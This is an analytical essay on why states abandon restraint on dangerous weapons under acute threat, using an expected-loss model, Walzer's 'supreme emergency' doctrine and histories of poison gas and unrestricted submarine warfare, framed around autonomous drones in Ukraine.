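# How acute wartime threats override long-term caution about risky autonomous technologies

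## The conflict between surviving now and avoiding danger later

States and engineers have often built weapons they believed to be dangerous in the long run, because they feared losing a war without them. Nazar Bigun's company in Lviv, Ukraine, writes software to steer drones when the enemy jams their radio links. According to dev.ua's *The CEO of Ukrainian NORDA Dynamics*, he has called a swarm of autonomous drones "the monster" and "a new nuclear weapon" for whichever side gets it first. His company has meanwhile raised $1 million to make drones more autonomous.

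When does fear of defeat override long-term caution, and does the caution return once the danger has passed? Poison gas, the atomic bomb and land mines all raised these questions. AI raises them again because AI developers and governments have made safety promises that have not yet been tested in a war between great powers.

### Terms

An *acute threat* is a danger of defeat or destruction that decision-makers expect within months or a few years. The definition depends on their expectation, so an acute threat may turn out to have been imaginary.

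*Restraint* is any limit on building or using a technology, whether a treaty, a national rule, a company's promise or a habit. An *override* is a decision to build or use a technology despite a recorded belief, rule or promise against doing so. The definition includes only recorded objections because many people remember having had doubts once a weapon has done its damage, and those memories may be wrong. A *reversal* is the full or partial restoration of restraint after an override. A country that uses a weapon in wartime and later gives it up by treaty has made a full reversal, while one that keeps the weapon but promises to use it only after an enemy has done so (a promise of *no first use*) has made a partial one.

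An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many drones described as autonomous weapons do less. The Lupynis drone in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) uses *terminal guidance*, which means it flies itself over the last 500 metres towards a target that a pilot has picked. An anti-personnel mine contains no software, but it is in one respect closer to the definition because nobody decides anything at the moment it explodes. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) describes the term as still ambiguous, with states at the United Nations negotiating over possible rules.

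The term *existential threat* causes confusion because people at war use it to mean a threat to the survival of their state or people, while those who write about AI risk often use it to mean a threat to the survival of humanity. The difference matters because a government facing conquest decides for itself how to respond, and if its response endangers everyone, most of the people in danger had no part in the decision.

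### The choice as an inequality

A small model separates the beliefs that go into such a decision. A state that weighs expected losses will adopt the technology if

(q0 − q1) · D > w · r · C

On the left side, q0 is the chance of defeat without the technology, q1 is the chance of defeat with it, and D is the loss from defeat. On the right side, r is the added chance of a later catastrophe if the state adopts the technology, C is the loss from that catastrophe, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives to that loss. The left side is therefore the expected loss the technology prevents now, and the right side is the expected loss it adds later, weighted by the decision-maker.

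Suppose that q0 = 0.5, q1 = 0.4 and D = 100. The technology then prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Suppose also that r = 0.02 and C = 400, and that the government gives the later catastrophe its full weight, so that w = 1. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 0.02 × 400 = 8. Because 8 is less than 10, a government that is neither reckless nor short-sighted builds the weapon, even though it believes the catastrophe would be four times as bad as losing the war.

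A small change in r can reverse the decision. The two sides are equal at r = 0.025, and at r = 0.03 the expected harm rises to 12 and the state should refuse. But nobody can measure the chance of a future catastrophe to within one percentage point, and people in the same trade disagree about it. Bigun sees a monster, while Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that worry about destructive weapons has been around "since the invention of fire or steel". Estimates of the chance of defeat are rough too, but a general staff can base them partly on a count of the enemy's divisions.

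The result also changes when most of the harm falls on other people. With r still at 0.03, a government that counted all the harm would refuse. But if three quarters of the catastrophe would fall on foreigners or people not yet born, and the government counts only its own quarter (w = 0.25), the right side drops from 12 to 3 and the government adopts by a wide margin. Similarly, a leader may discount whatever happens after they expect to leave office.

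If the catastrophe is the end of humanity, 400 is far too low a value for C. With C = 10,000 and r back at 0.02, the right side at full weight is 200, which is twenty times the benefit. A government would adopt the technology only if it gave that outcome less than a twentieth of its full weight. Governments can do this without ill intent, because an official whose job is to defend one country has little reason to count harm to the rest of the world.

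Mistakes about the enemy affect the other side of the inequality, which depends on how much the weapon reduces the chance of defeat. Believing that an enemy is ahead in the same technology tends to make this reduction look larger, because the state seems likely to lose without the weapon and roughly evenly matched if it has one. Suppose the true chances of defeat are 0.25 without the weapon and 0.2 with it, rather than 0.5 and 0.4. The benefit is then only 5, against an expected harm of 8, so a state that adopts the weapon has made a mistake even though its reasoning was sound.

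The American "missile gap" was an error of this kind. In the late 1950s, leading experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use its lead to strike first. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four such missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty in service. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that officials had sidelined dissenting views from the Army and Navy, and that the true numbers stayed secret for years. The American rush hastened the situation in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The essay also counts the race for the atomic bomb as an error of this kind, because the rival German programme never became a serious effort. Two mistaken races do not show that such fears are usually mistaken,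 and the essay concedes that some sprints for new weapons are justified.

Software may make the problem worse, because satellite photos can reveal a missile site but not how well a targeting program works. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so push its rivals into pursuing abilities that may not exist.

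A state's beliefs about its rivals also affect r, the *added* chance of catastrophe from its decision to build. If a rival is going to build the technology whatever happens, the state's own decision adds little to the danger, and r is close to zero. The argument "if we don't, they will" is powerful because it makes building seem both more beneficial and less dangerous. If the claim is false, a state that believes it will misjudge both the benefit and the danger. The claim can also become true because people believed it, since one state's programme gives its rivals a reason to start their own.

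The model helps identify which belief a decision rested on. War cabinets do not make such calculations, and some would object to measuring a massacre and a distant risk in the same units.

### Why a promise made in peace may not hold in war

In peacetime, defeat is unlikely. Suppose its probability is 0.05 without the technology and 0.04 with it. The benefit of adopting the technology is then 1 and the long-term harm is still 8, so a government can sincerely promise restraint. When war comes, the probabilities return to 0.5 and 0.4 and the benefit rises to 10, so the government breaks its promise even though its values haven't changed.

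In peacetime, a government may have good reason to promise restraint even in war, rather than restraint "except in war". Suppose that a believable promise would persuade a rival to hold back too, and that the rival's restraint is worth 5. The government expects that keeping the promise in wartime would mean giving up the 10 that the technology offers, but would avoid the 8 of later risk and gain the 5. It comes out 3 ahead, so it promises. When war breaks out, the rival has already either held back or not, and nothing the government does will change that. The 5 no longer counts, which leaves 10 against 8, so the government does best by breaking its promise. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that was the best available when somebody made it, even allowing for bad cases, stops being the best when the bad case arrives.

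Rivals can make the same calculation. If they expect the promise to fail, they will not hold back in the first place, so the promise has no benefit even in peacetime.

A promise is more likely to hold if the rival can still answer in kind during the war, because the rival's restraint is then still at stake and the 5 stays in the sum. Outsiders can also attach a penalty to breaking the promise, such as the loss of an ally; in this example, any penalty worth more than 2 would be enough. Or a state can destroy its stocks and close its factories, so that it cannot get the weapon quickly when it wants it. A public statement of good intentions does none of these things. Many agreements instead contain an *escape clause*, which lets a party drop the commitment in stated circumstances, such as war or a rival's progress. This is more honest than a promise that will fail, but it removes the restraint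 when the temptation is greatest.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." As a prediction, this is close to what the inequality gives for a large D. The best-known argument that a state would sometimes be *right* to act this way comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer.

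Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and developed it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). For Walzer, the rule that soldiers may never deliberately attack civilians rests on human rights and ordinarily holds whatever the benefits of breaking it. Leaders may override it only when the danger is so close that no other means of fighting and winning remain, and is "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as massacre on a large scale. The threat of ordinary defeat is not enough. Walzer considers Britain's bombing of German cities defensible from 1940 until 1942, while a Nazi victory seemed near, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. He considers the atomic attacks on Japan unjustified because the United States was not facing defeat. In his view, even a justified override carries guilt, and he approves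 of the British government's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war.

The main objection is that almost any leader can claim a supreme emergency. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, notes that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would bring massacre and expulsion. Bellamy does not find the argument very plausible, but Walzer's doctrine allows someone to make it. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, a chapter on Walzer's idea, discusses the related possibility that the exception is neutral, so that an enemy may use it too. In that case, if both sides in a war fear destruction, both may drop the same rule at once.

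*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exception as "tightly cabined", since it applies only to a just war and only where the forbidden act is truly necessary. In *Arguing About War*, Walzer answers the broader complaint that people misuse the language of just war by replying that false friends exploit the idea of friendship, yet nobody gives up the idea for that reason. This seems a good reason to keep the concept, but it is less reassuring about how governments will use the exception. People usually have years to find out a false friend, whereas in an emergency the government that claims the exception also judges the claim, in a hurry and often on secret evidence.

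Another of Bellamy's objections matters more for the history of weapons. Walzer's case assumes that Britain in 1940 had to choose between bombing cities and risking destruction, which Walzer admits is a simplification. Bellamy argues that the air force had narrowed the choice itself, long before. In 1918 the chief of the British air staff was already recommending bombing crowded industrial centres to break workers' morale, and Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, pressed the same view for two decades. Another officer, John Slessor, proposed in lectures between 1931 and 1934 that aircraft should attack an enemy army's supply lines and headquarters instead. American aircraft did this to great effect before the Normandy landings of 1944. Bombing cities achieved less than its advocates had hoped. German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942.

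In the inequality, q0 should be the chance of defeat under the *best alternative*, but the British government was comparing city bombing with doing nothing. If some other strategy would have cut the chance of defeat from 0.5 to 0.43, the forbidden strategy, at 0.4, adds a benefit of only 3. This helps Walzer's critics only to a point. By the autumn of 1940 Britain had no army left in France for Slessor's aircraft to support, so the better option needed preparation in the 1930s and could not simply be adopted during the crisis. This is partly why the philosopher Brian Orend thinks an absolute ban is unrealistic and describes a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every available choice is wrong.

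Walzer was writing about ways of fighting, such as a bombing campaign that a government could call off in 1942. But a government cannot make its engineers, or anyone else's, forget how to build a weapon, so an exception meant to end with the emergency may have effects that outlast it. Walzer later added that the forbidden act must not bring about a worse disaster, such as the destruction of humanity. This condition brings r and C back into the argument, but leaders would have to estimate them when they are least able to do so.

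### Questions for comparing cases

Six questions make it possible to compare cases as far apart as poison gas and self-guiding drones.

- What did people fear beforehand? The evidence has to come from before the decision. In October 2026 Ukraine's drone chief warned that humanity is "losing control" of AI weapons, as Amir (2026) reported in *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. A warning like that, years into a war, shows that the worry exists, but not that anyone weighed it before building the weapons.
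- What was the acute threat, and how soon did decision-makers expect it?
- Was the threat real? A fear can be reasonable on the evidence of the time and still be wrong, so this needs one answer for what people could have known and another for what historians have since found.
- Who decided? Engineers, generals, ministers and company directors bear different shares of the later cost, and the person who had the doubts was often not the person with the authority.
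- What alternatives existed, and had anyone prepared them?
- What happened to restraint afterwards? It may have returned in full or in part, or the override may have become the new normal.

The historical record overrepresents cases in which governments built feared weapons. Building one leaves behind factories, budgets, casualties and the memoirs of remorseful scientists, while a decision to drop one may leave only a single memorandum in a closed archive. The famous cases can therefore show how caution gives way, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, and anyone who reads only about them will come to think it inevitable. Missing records don't prove restraint either, since some of the weapons that nobody built would never have worked.

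## Poison gas and submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1899 to 1945

By 1939 most of the major powers had accepted treaty limits on poison gas and on submarines sinking merchant ships without warning, both of which had been used in the First World War. The limit on gas largely held between the major powers in Europe until 1945, but the limit on submarines lasted about six weeks in the Atlantic, and the United States dropped it in the Pacific within hours of entering the war. Some of the same governments kept one limit and broke the other, so a good explanation of the restraint on gas should also explain why there was so little restraint at sea.

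### The declaration of 1899 and the attack at Ypres

States limited gas weapons before anyone had used them in a major war. According to *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017), a history of Britain's chemical weapons programme, Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 peace conference at The Hague because he feared that an arms race with Germany would weaken Russia's economy and his regime. In the conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

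The declaration's wording left several gaps. A shell that scattered shrapnel as well as gas had more than one object, and gas released from a cylinder needed no projectile. Schmidt counts irritants such as tear gas as a third gap. The declaration also applied only to wars among its parties, and it lapsed for all of them as soon as an outside state joined the fighting. A separate Hague convention banned "poison or poisoned arms" in general terms, so a state that relied on the gaps in the declaration also had to explain why its gas did not count as poison.

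On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from steel cylinders and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. A German newspaper, the Kölnische Zeitung, soon argued that international law permitted such gas clouds and that they were an unusually mild way to fight. The legal argument troubled the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, who told King George V on 26 April that the Germans had perhaps not broken the literal terms of the agreement. But his government knew that the British public would not accept a distinction between gas released from cylinders and gas fired in shells.

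The gas opened a four-mile hole in the Allied line. The German army had not expected this and had no reserves ready to go through it. Allied propaganda put the losses at 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded, figures that historians generally consider exaggerated. Schmidt says only that the Allies lost hundreds of soldiers, if not thousands.

Fritz Haber, the chemist who did most to develop the German gases, complained that Germany would have won if the army had launched a full offensive instead of an "experiment". In a 1924 publication he also defended gas as no more horrible than flying metal. He wrote that it killed a smaller share of the people it injured, that it did not mutilate them, and that nobody knew of any lasting harm. The first claim has some support, since British researchers also concluded that gas was more useful for disabling soldiers than for killing them. The last is much weaker,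 because many gassed soldiers had symptoms for years. Haber published this defence nine years after Ypres, so it is poor evidence of what he thought beforehand. His complaint about the wasted offensive is better evidence of what he wanted from gas, which was a way out of the stalemate. Germany in 1915 faced a long war of attrition that it might lose, but it was in no immediate danger of being destroyed.

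Britain began to abandon its own restraint the next day, when Sir John French, who commanded the British forces in France, asked London for gas "of the most effective kind". Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that he had to consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". Soon afterwards he told one of the scientists investigating the attack to "do his damnedest" to make retaliation possible. The attack also led Joseph Barcroft, a Cambridge physiologist with a Quaker upbringing, to set aside his scruples and work on chemical weapons.

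The first British gas offensive, at Loos in September 1915, largely failed. The wind changed and blew the gas onto hundreds of British soldiers. Britain suffered more than 50,000 casualties in the battle and gained almost no ground. It also became the first country to break the literal terms of the 1899 declaration when it fired gas bombs from its new Stokes mortar. In December 1915, Germany introduced phosgene, which is eighteen times as toxic as chlorine, and the Allies were using it by the following June. Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, in July 1917. The two sides fired an estimated 66 million gas shells during the war. By its end, about a quarter of all artillery shells contained chemicals, according to the International Churchill Society (2022).

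### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and it set up no inspections. Britain and France accepted it with reservations, under which it bound them only towards other parties and no longer applied towards an enemy that used gas first. Schmidt describes the result as a "no-first-use" agreement. The United States, which wanted to keep tear gas, did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

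Under such an agreement the main penalty for using gas is retaliation in kind, so each party has a reason to keep gas of its own. In May 1920 the British cabinet secretly accepted a committee's advice to speed up chemical warfare research, because a country unready for gas risked "sudden and irretrievable disaster". The committee also thought defensive and offensive research could not be separated, since neither made sense without the other. A month later Winston Churchill, then war minister, put it more mildly to the House of Commons, saying the government would keep its testing station at Porton Down open until the League of Nations had settled its attitude to chemical warfare. The scientific staff at Porton grew from 23 in 1922 to 152 in 1938, and secret intelligence suggested that almost every country that had signed the protocol was also working on offensive weapons.

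Some states broke the ban before 1939, against opponents that could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan began using it in China in 1937.

### Britain's plans of 1940 and 1944

When war broke out in Europe in 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised to observe the protocol. But according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, British staff officers noted in April 1940 that the policy was to use gas only in retaliation, and suggested that this might be different "when the gloves are really off".

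The fall of France in June made a German invasion seem close. A draft directive of 24 June allowed the air force commander in Northern Ireland to use gas against German troops and any members of the Irish Republican Army who supported them, according to Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas*. In England, aircraft were to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans came ashore, whether or not the Germans had used gas themselves. Carrying out this plan would have broken Britain's promise. On 30 June Churchill, by then prime minister, wrote in a memo quoted by the defence news site 19FortyFive that there could be "no better points for application of mustard" than beaches where an enemy had landed.

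By the autumn the instructions were stricter. Churchill wrote on 28 September, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), dated 8 October, still listed troops on landing beaches among the best targets, but only after a German gas attack. The Air Staff also pointed out that waiting would delay a response, because crews would need about twelve hours to fit the spraying equipment before they could take off.

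The change may reflect a less immediate danger of invasion, but Britain also had good reason to fear a gas war in 1940. In an intelligence paper that October, Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940) thought Germany was well equipped to start one whenever it suited, and expected its decision to depend on whether Britain could retaliate more effectively. In January the chiefs of staff, Pound, Dill and Portal (1941), reported that Britain's defences against gas were in fairly good order but its preparations for retaliation were not. A German landing would have been close to Walzer's supreme emergency, and nobody knows whether Britain would have kept to "never begin" if one had happened.

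Churchill again considered using poison gas in the summer of 1944, after German V-1 flying bombs had killed 2,700 people in Britain. In a memo of 6 July, he asked for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and wrote of drenching the cities of the Ruhr with it, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). He would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year.

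Churchill was also thinking of the V-2 rocket, which Germany had not yet launched. According to *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987), intelligence officers expected the V-2 to carry a warhead of three to seven tons and feared that each one might cause up to 4,000 casualties. The real warhead weighed one ton. R. V. Jones, head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, attended a meeting on 18 July at which Churchill proposed threatening Germany with gas if it launched the rockets. Several people spoke firmly against the idea and nobody supported it.

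The military planners replied on 26 July that gas attacks would not be decisive and would divert aircraft from the more effective bombing of German industry and cities. They thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and might also use gas elsewhere in Europe or against Allied prisoners. Churchill answered that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report", but he gave way. He complained privately that he could not make headway "against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

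Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) attributes the restraint on both sides entirely to mutual deterrence, and the planners' report did argue on purely military grounds. But Churchill had asked for such a report, to be written by sensible people and not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so it cannot show whether the planners also had moral objections. His complaint mentions "parsons", which suggests that somebody did. Press stories have since drawn on the episode to claim that he was eager to use gas, a view that Langworth (2013) dismisses as a myth. Churchill did ask about first use in the July minute, but he set a high bar for it and then accepted his advisers' refusal.

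### American proposals for gas against Japan

The Pacific war is a better test of whether fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas, because that fear largely disappeared before the war ended. In December 1943, after more than 3,400 American casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan. He argued that Japan could not retaliate, since American aircraft controlled the skies. General Thomas Handy, of the Army's operations staff, refused, arguing that Germany might retaliate instead, just as the Allies were preparing to land in France.

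Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed this objection. Three weeks later General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japanese troops who were fighting to the death from fixed defences. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, and Japan only 7,500. An Army staff paper said that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but only to a limited extent. It also predicted that the American public would come to accept the use of gas. Earlier in the war, about three quarters of Americans had opposed starting gas warfare, but by mid-1945 about 40 percent supported it.

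American forces still did not use gas. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, reminded Marshall that in 1943 Franklin Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using it first, and Marshall apparently never took the plan to Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman. Fear of retaliation cannot explain much of this restraint. But the war ended less than three months after Marshall's proposal and before the planned invasion of Japan, so American leaders never had to decide whether to keep the pledge amid the casualties an invasion would have brought. American Heritage suggests that Truman might have agreed to use gas if the fighting had continued into the winter.

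### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its breaches

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, 82 years after the gas attack at Ypres, closed most of the gaps in the earlier agreements. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, allows no reservations to its articles, and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to factories and depots. Parties may no longer use gas even in retaliation. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that parties had declared, completing about as full a reversal as any widely used weapon has undergone.

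Some parties have broken the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW later held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In May 2024 the US State Department said that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers, and had also used tear gas as a weapon. That November the OPCW reported finding the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. It confirmed CS in more samples in 2025 but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread, which Russia denies.

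The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, because it can drive soldiers out of cover and into the path of other weapons. Irritants were one of the gaps in the 1899 declaration and a reason for American reluctance after 1925, and they are still where the ban is easiest to weaken. Like the victims of gas attacks in the 1930s, Syria's rebels and Ukraine's army have no gas to use in reply.

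### The rule that crews must be safe

Limits on attacking merchant ships were much older than the submarine. A warship was supposed to stop and search a merchant ship, and to sink it only in exceptional circumstances and after taking off the people on board. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied the same rule to submarines, and a protocol of 1936 renewed it without a time limit. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, by Mallison and Mallison, sets out the text, which barred warships from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety". Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near enough in the existing weather. The rule made exceptions for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

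A submarine could hardly obey the rule because it had too few sailors to crew a captured ship and almost no room for prisoners, and a single gun could sink it on the surface. Governments could therefore make the rule unworkable by arming their merchant ships, as Britain had done in the First World War. Diplomats could have addressed this at the Washington naval conference of 1921 to 1922, when an Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, answered that no term in international law was better understood. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a book review, notes that Hyman Rickover, then a young American naval officer, predicted in 1935 that navies would ignore the treaty because it protected armed and unarmed ships alike.

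When the war began, Germany's instructions to its submarine commanders included the 1936 rules. A British handbook of 1938 had already told merchant captains how to fight back. Soon after war broke out, the Admiralty armed their ships, had them report submarines by radio and, on 1 October 1939, announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if they could. On 17 October the U-boat commander, Karl Dönitz, ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, on the ground that they would resist. This sequence comes from the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Dönitz, reproduced by PHDN, a history website. Over the following months Germany extended its attacks to Greek ships, then to all ships in certain zones. Each step had a justification in what the other side's ships were doing, and none seemed by itself to end the rule.

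### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships more strongly than almost any other country. German sinkings were a main reason it entered the First World War. An American advisory committee told the Washington conference that the public would bring down any administration that tried to permit unlimited submarine warfare. In 1941 Roosevelt still called freedom of the seas the basis of all freedom.

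At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent an eight-word order: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." It looks like a decision made in shock. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, argues that it was nothing of the kind. Holwitt, an American submarine officer and historian, writes that the Navy did not act "on a whim or in reprisal". The archives show a year of preparation:

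- In December 1940 a new war plan let the Navy's commanders in the Pacific and Asia declare areas closed to merchant ships. They could capture ships that entered, but not sink them.
- In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas.
- In March the Naval War College recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan. The General Board, the Navy's senior advisory body, rejected the proposal, but Stark kept the report.
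- By September Stark and his chief war planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, had decided to authorise unrestricted submarine warfare as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation to avenge.
- In October Turner sent word to Hart that the authorisation would come within a week of the outbreak of war. On 27 November Stark promised it immediately.

Japan depended on imported oil, metal and food, and American planners had intended for decades to defeat it by blockade. By late 1940 the Navy had too few surface ships to impose one, so it would have to rely on submarines.

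The decision came before Pearl Harbor, so the attack cannot have caused it. The plan did not depend on a surprise attack either, because Stark had promised Hart the authorisation however the war began. Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Washington probably did not know this when the order went out.

The shock of Pearl Harbor made the order easier to accept. One submarine officer there later asked who could have had "moral qualms about killing Japanese" after the carnage. Another, Dick Voge, had trained for what he called an ethical war, and said the order startled him as much as the Japanese attack. The Navy had considered blaming the policy on Japanese atrocities in China, but after Pearl Harbor it hardly needed to justify it. An override that looks like a reaction to an outrage may therefore have been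 planned beforehand, and historians trying to explain it should look at what planners were writing the year before.

The officers who ordered unrestricted submarine warfare had not made the earlier promises against it. According to Wisecup's (2010) review of *Execute Against Japan*, Stark knew that the State Department would never agree to such a policy, so he did not raise it before the war. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark or Turner had consulted the civilian leadership, and considers this a troubling breach of civilian control. HistoryNet is less certain that civilian leaders were left out, because Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely and liked to leave no record of sensitive decisions. It also disputes Holwitt's claim that Hart gave his own order hours before Stark's arrived. Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* reports that some twenty years later an officer recalled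 getting Roosevelt's approval after the order had gone out, but no record from the time confirms it. On either account, Congress and the public had no chance to object in advance.

### What followed at sea

American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships and 201 warships. Of the 122,000 sailors in Japan's pre-war merchant fleet, 27,000 died and another 89,000 were wounded or otherwise incapacitated. By early 1945 almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan. The loss of food imports left civilians hungry and contributed to an unknown but probably very large number of deaths. After the surrender, Japan's cabinet told its parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat.

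The Navy abandoned the rule without replacing it. Its instructions on the law of naval warfare, reissued in April 1944, still required submarine commanders to obey Article 22, which those commanders had been breaking under orders for more than two years. Slade Cutter, one of the most successful captains, was disgusted after sinking three small fishing boats in three days, and asked his admiral what to do about such boats in future. The admiral told him, "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains carried on.

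In January 1943 another captain, Dudley Morton, had ordered his crew to fire on lifeboats and survivors from the troopship *Buyo Maru*. He reasoned that every soldier who reached shore could cost an American life. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. In all, 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died from the sinking, the gunfire, drowning and fighting among the survivors. Nobody punished Morton. Holwitt considers the killings a direct consequence of the policy. The connection is plausible, because once the Navy had stopped distinguishing between warships and merchant ships, Morton could claim to be extending the same logic.

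In September 1942 a German submarine in the Atlantic sank the British troopship *Laconia*, which was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The submarine's captain radioed for help in uncoded language and promised not to attack rescuers. Dönitz sent other submarines, which towed lifeboats towards Africa until an American bomber attacked one of the submarines. He then forbade his crews to rescue survivors. Mallison and Mallison consider both ordering the bombing and carrying it out to be war crimes on their face, and link the attack to the deaths of uncounted Allied seamen under the new German order.

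### The judgment on Dönitz

At Nuremberg the prosecution accused Dönitz of waging submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 rules. The tribunal declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. It found, however, that he had broken the rules by ordering the sinking of neutral ships in declared zones, because the states that made the rules knew about such zones and had allowed no exception for them. The tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison but did not base the sentence on the submarine campaign. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cited evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had done the same in the Pacific from its first day of war.

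The court could hardly have punished Dönitz for a practice the victors had shared, but its solution left in force a rule that a navy could break without much fear of punishment. Mallison and Mallison make the opposite criticism, arguing that most neutral ships in the Atlantic zones had become part of the Allied war effort, often under British pressure, and were lawful targets. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare* cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Robert Tucker, who held that merchant ships' old immunity made sense only while they posed no threat to warships and played no part in military operations.

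The 1936 protocol remains in force. A group of lawyers and naval experts restated its rules in the San Remo Manual of 1994, but with exceptions for merchant ships that carry serious weapons, sail in an enemy convoy or otherwise contribute effectively to military action. Those exceptions could cover many ships in a major war. Nimitz said at the time of the trials that the United States would probably wage unrestricted submarine warfare again. These rules are at most a partial reversal of wartime practice, and no large naval war has tested them.

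### Why the two limits fared differently

Fear of retaliation fits much of the record. Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities, while the states that did use gas in the 1930s chose victims who could not retaliate in kind. During the war, only breaking the promise about gas risked losing the enemy's restraint, because the threat at sea was one-sided. Britain depended on imports and had already cut off most of Germany's sea trade with surface ships, so it had little left to threaten. Japan likewise depended on its merchant ships far more than the United States did.

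But fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint on gas. Germany had about 70,000 tons of chemical agents and did not use them against Allied armies even in the spring of 1945, when the regime had little left to lose. Both sides also bombed cities with high explosive even though they expected to be bombed in return, so deterrence alone cannot explain why they treated killing city-dwellers with gas as forbidden and killing them with explosives as normal.

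In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the stigma on gas grew out of a particular history, beginning with the Hague declaration, that made gas a forbidden category in its own right. Cruelty alone cannot explain the stigma, in his view, since other weapons are as cruel. Soldiers and politicians then had to justify any use of gas in a way they did not have to justify shells or bombs. Churchill thought it absurd to apply morality to gas when the bombing of open cities had gone from forbidden to routine, and he compared the change to fashions in the length of skirts.

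Stigma had a real effect in Washington, where Roosevelt's pledge discouraged officers from even planning to use gas first. It is a poor explanation of Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering Jews with gas throughout these years. Submarines carried a stigma too. At the Washington conference the British delegate Lord Lee called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy", and the United States had gone to war over its use. But the stigma on gas covered any use between armies, apart from arguments about tear gas, so a violation would be obvious to everyone. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises endless questions about how much and where. Navies kept their submarines and could lawfully sink warships with them, so the submarine rule depended on what counted as a merchant ship. Arming merchant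 ships and sailing them in convoys could gradually blur that distinction.

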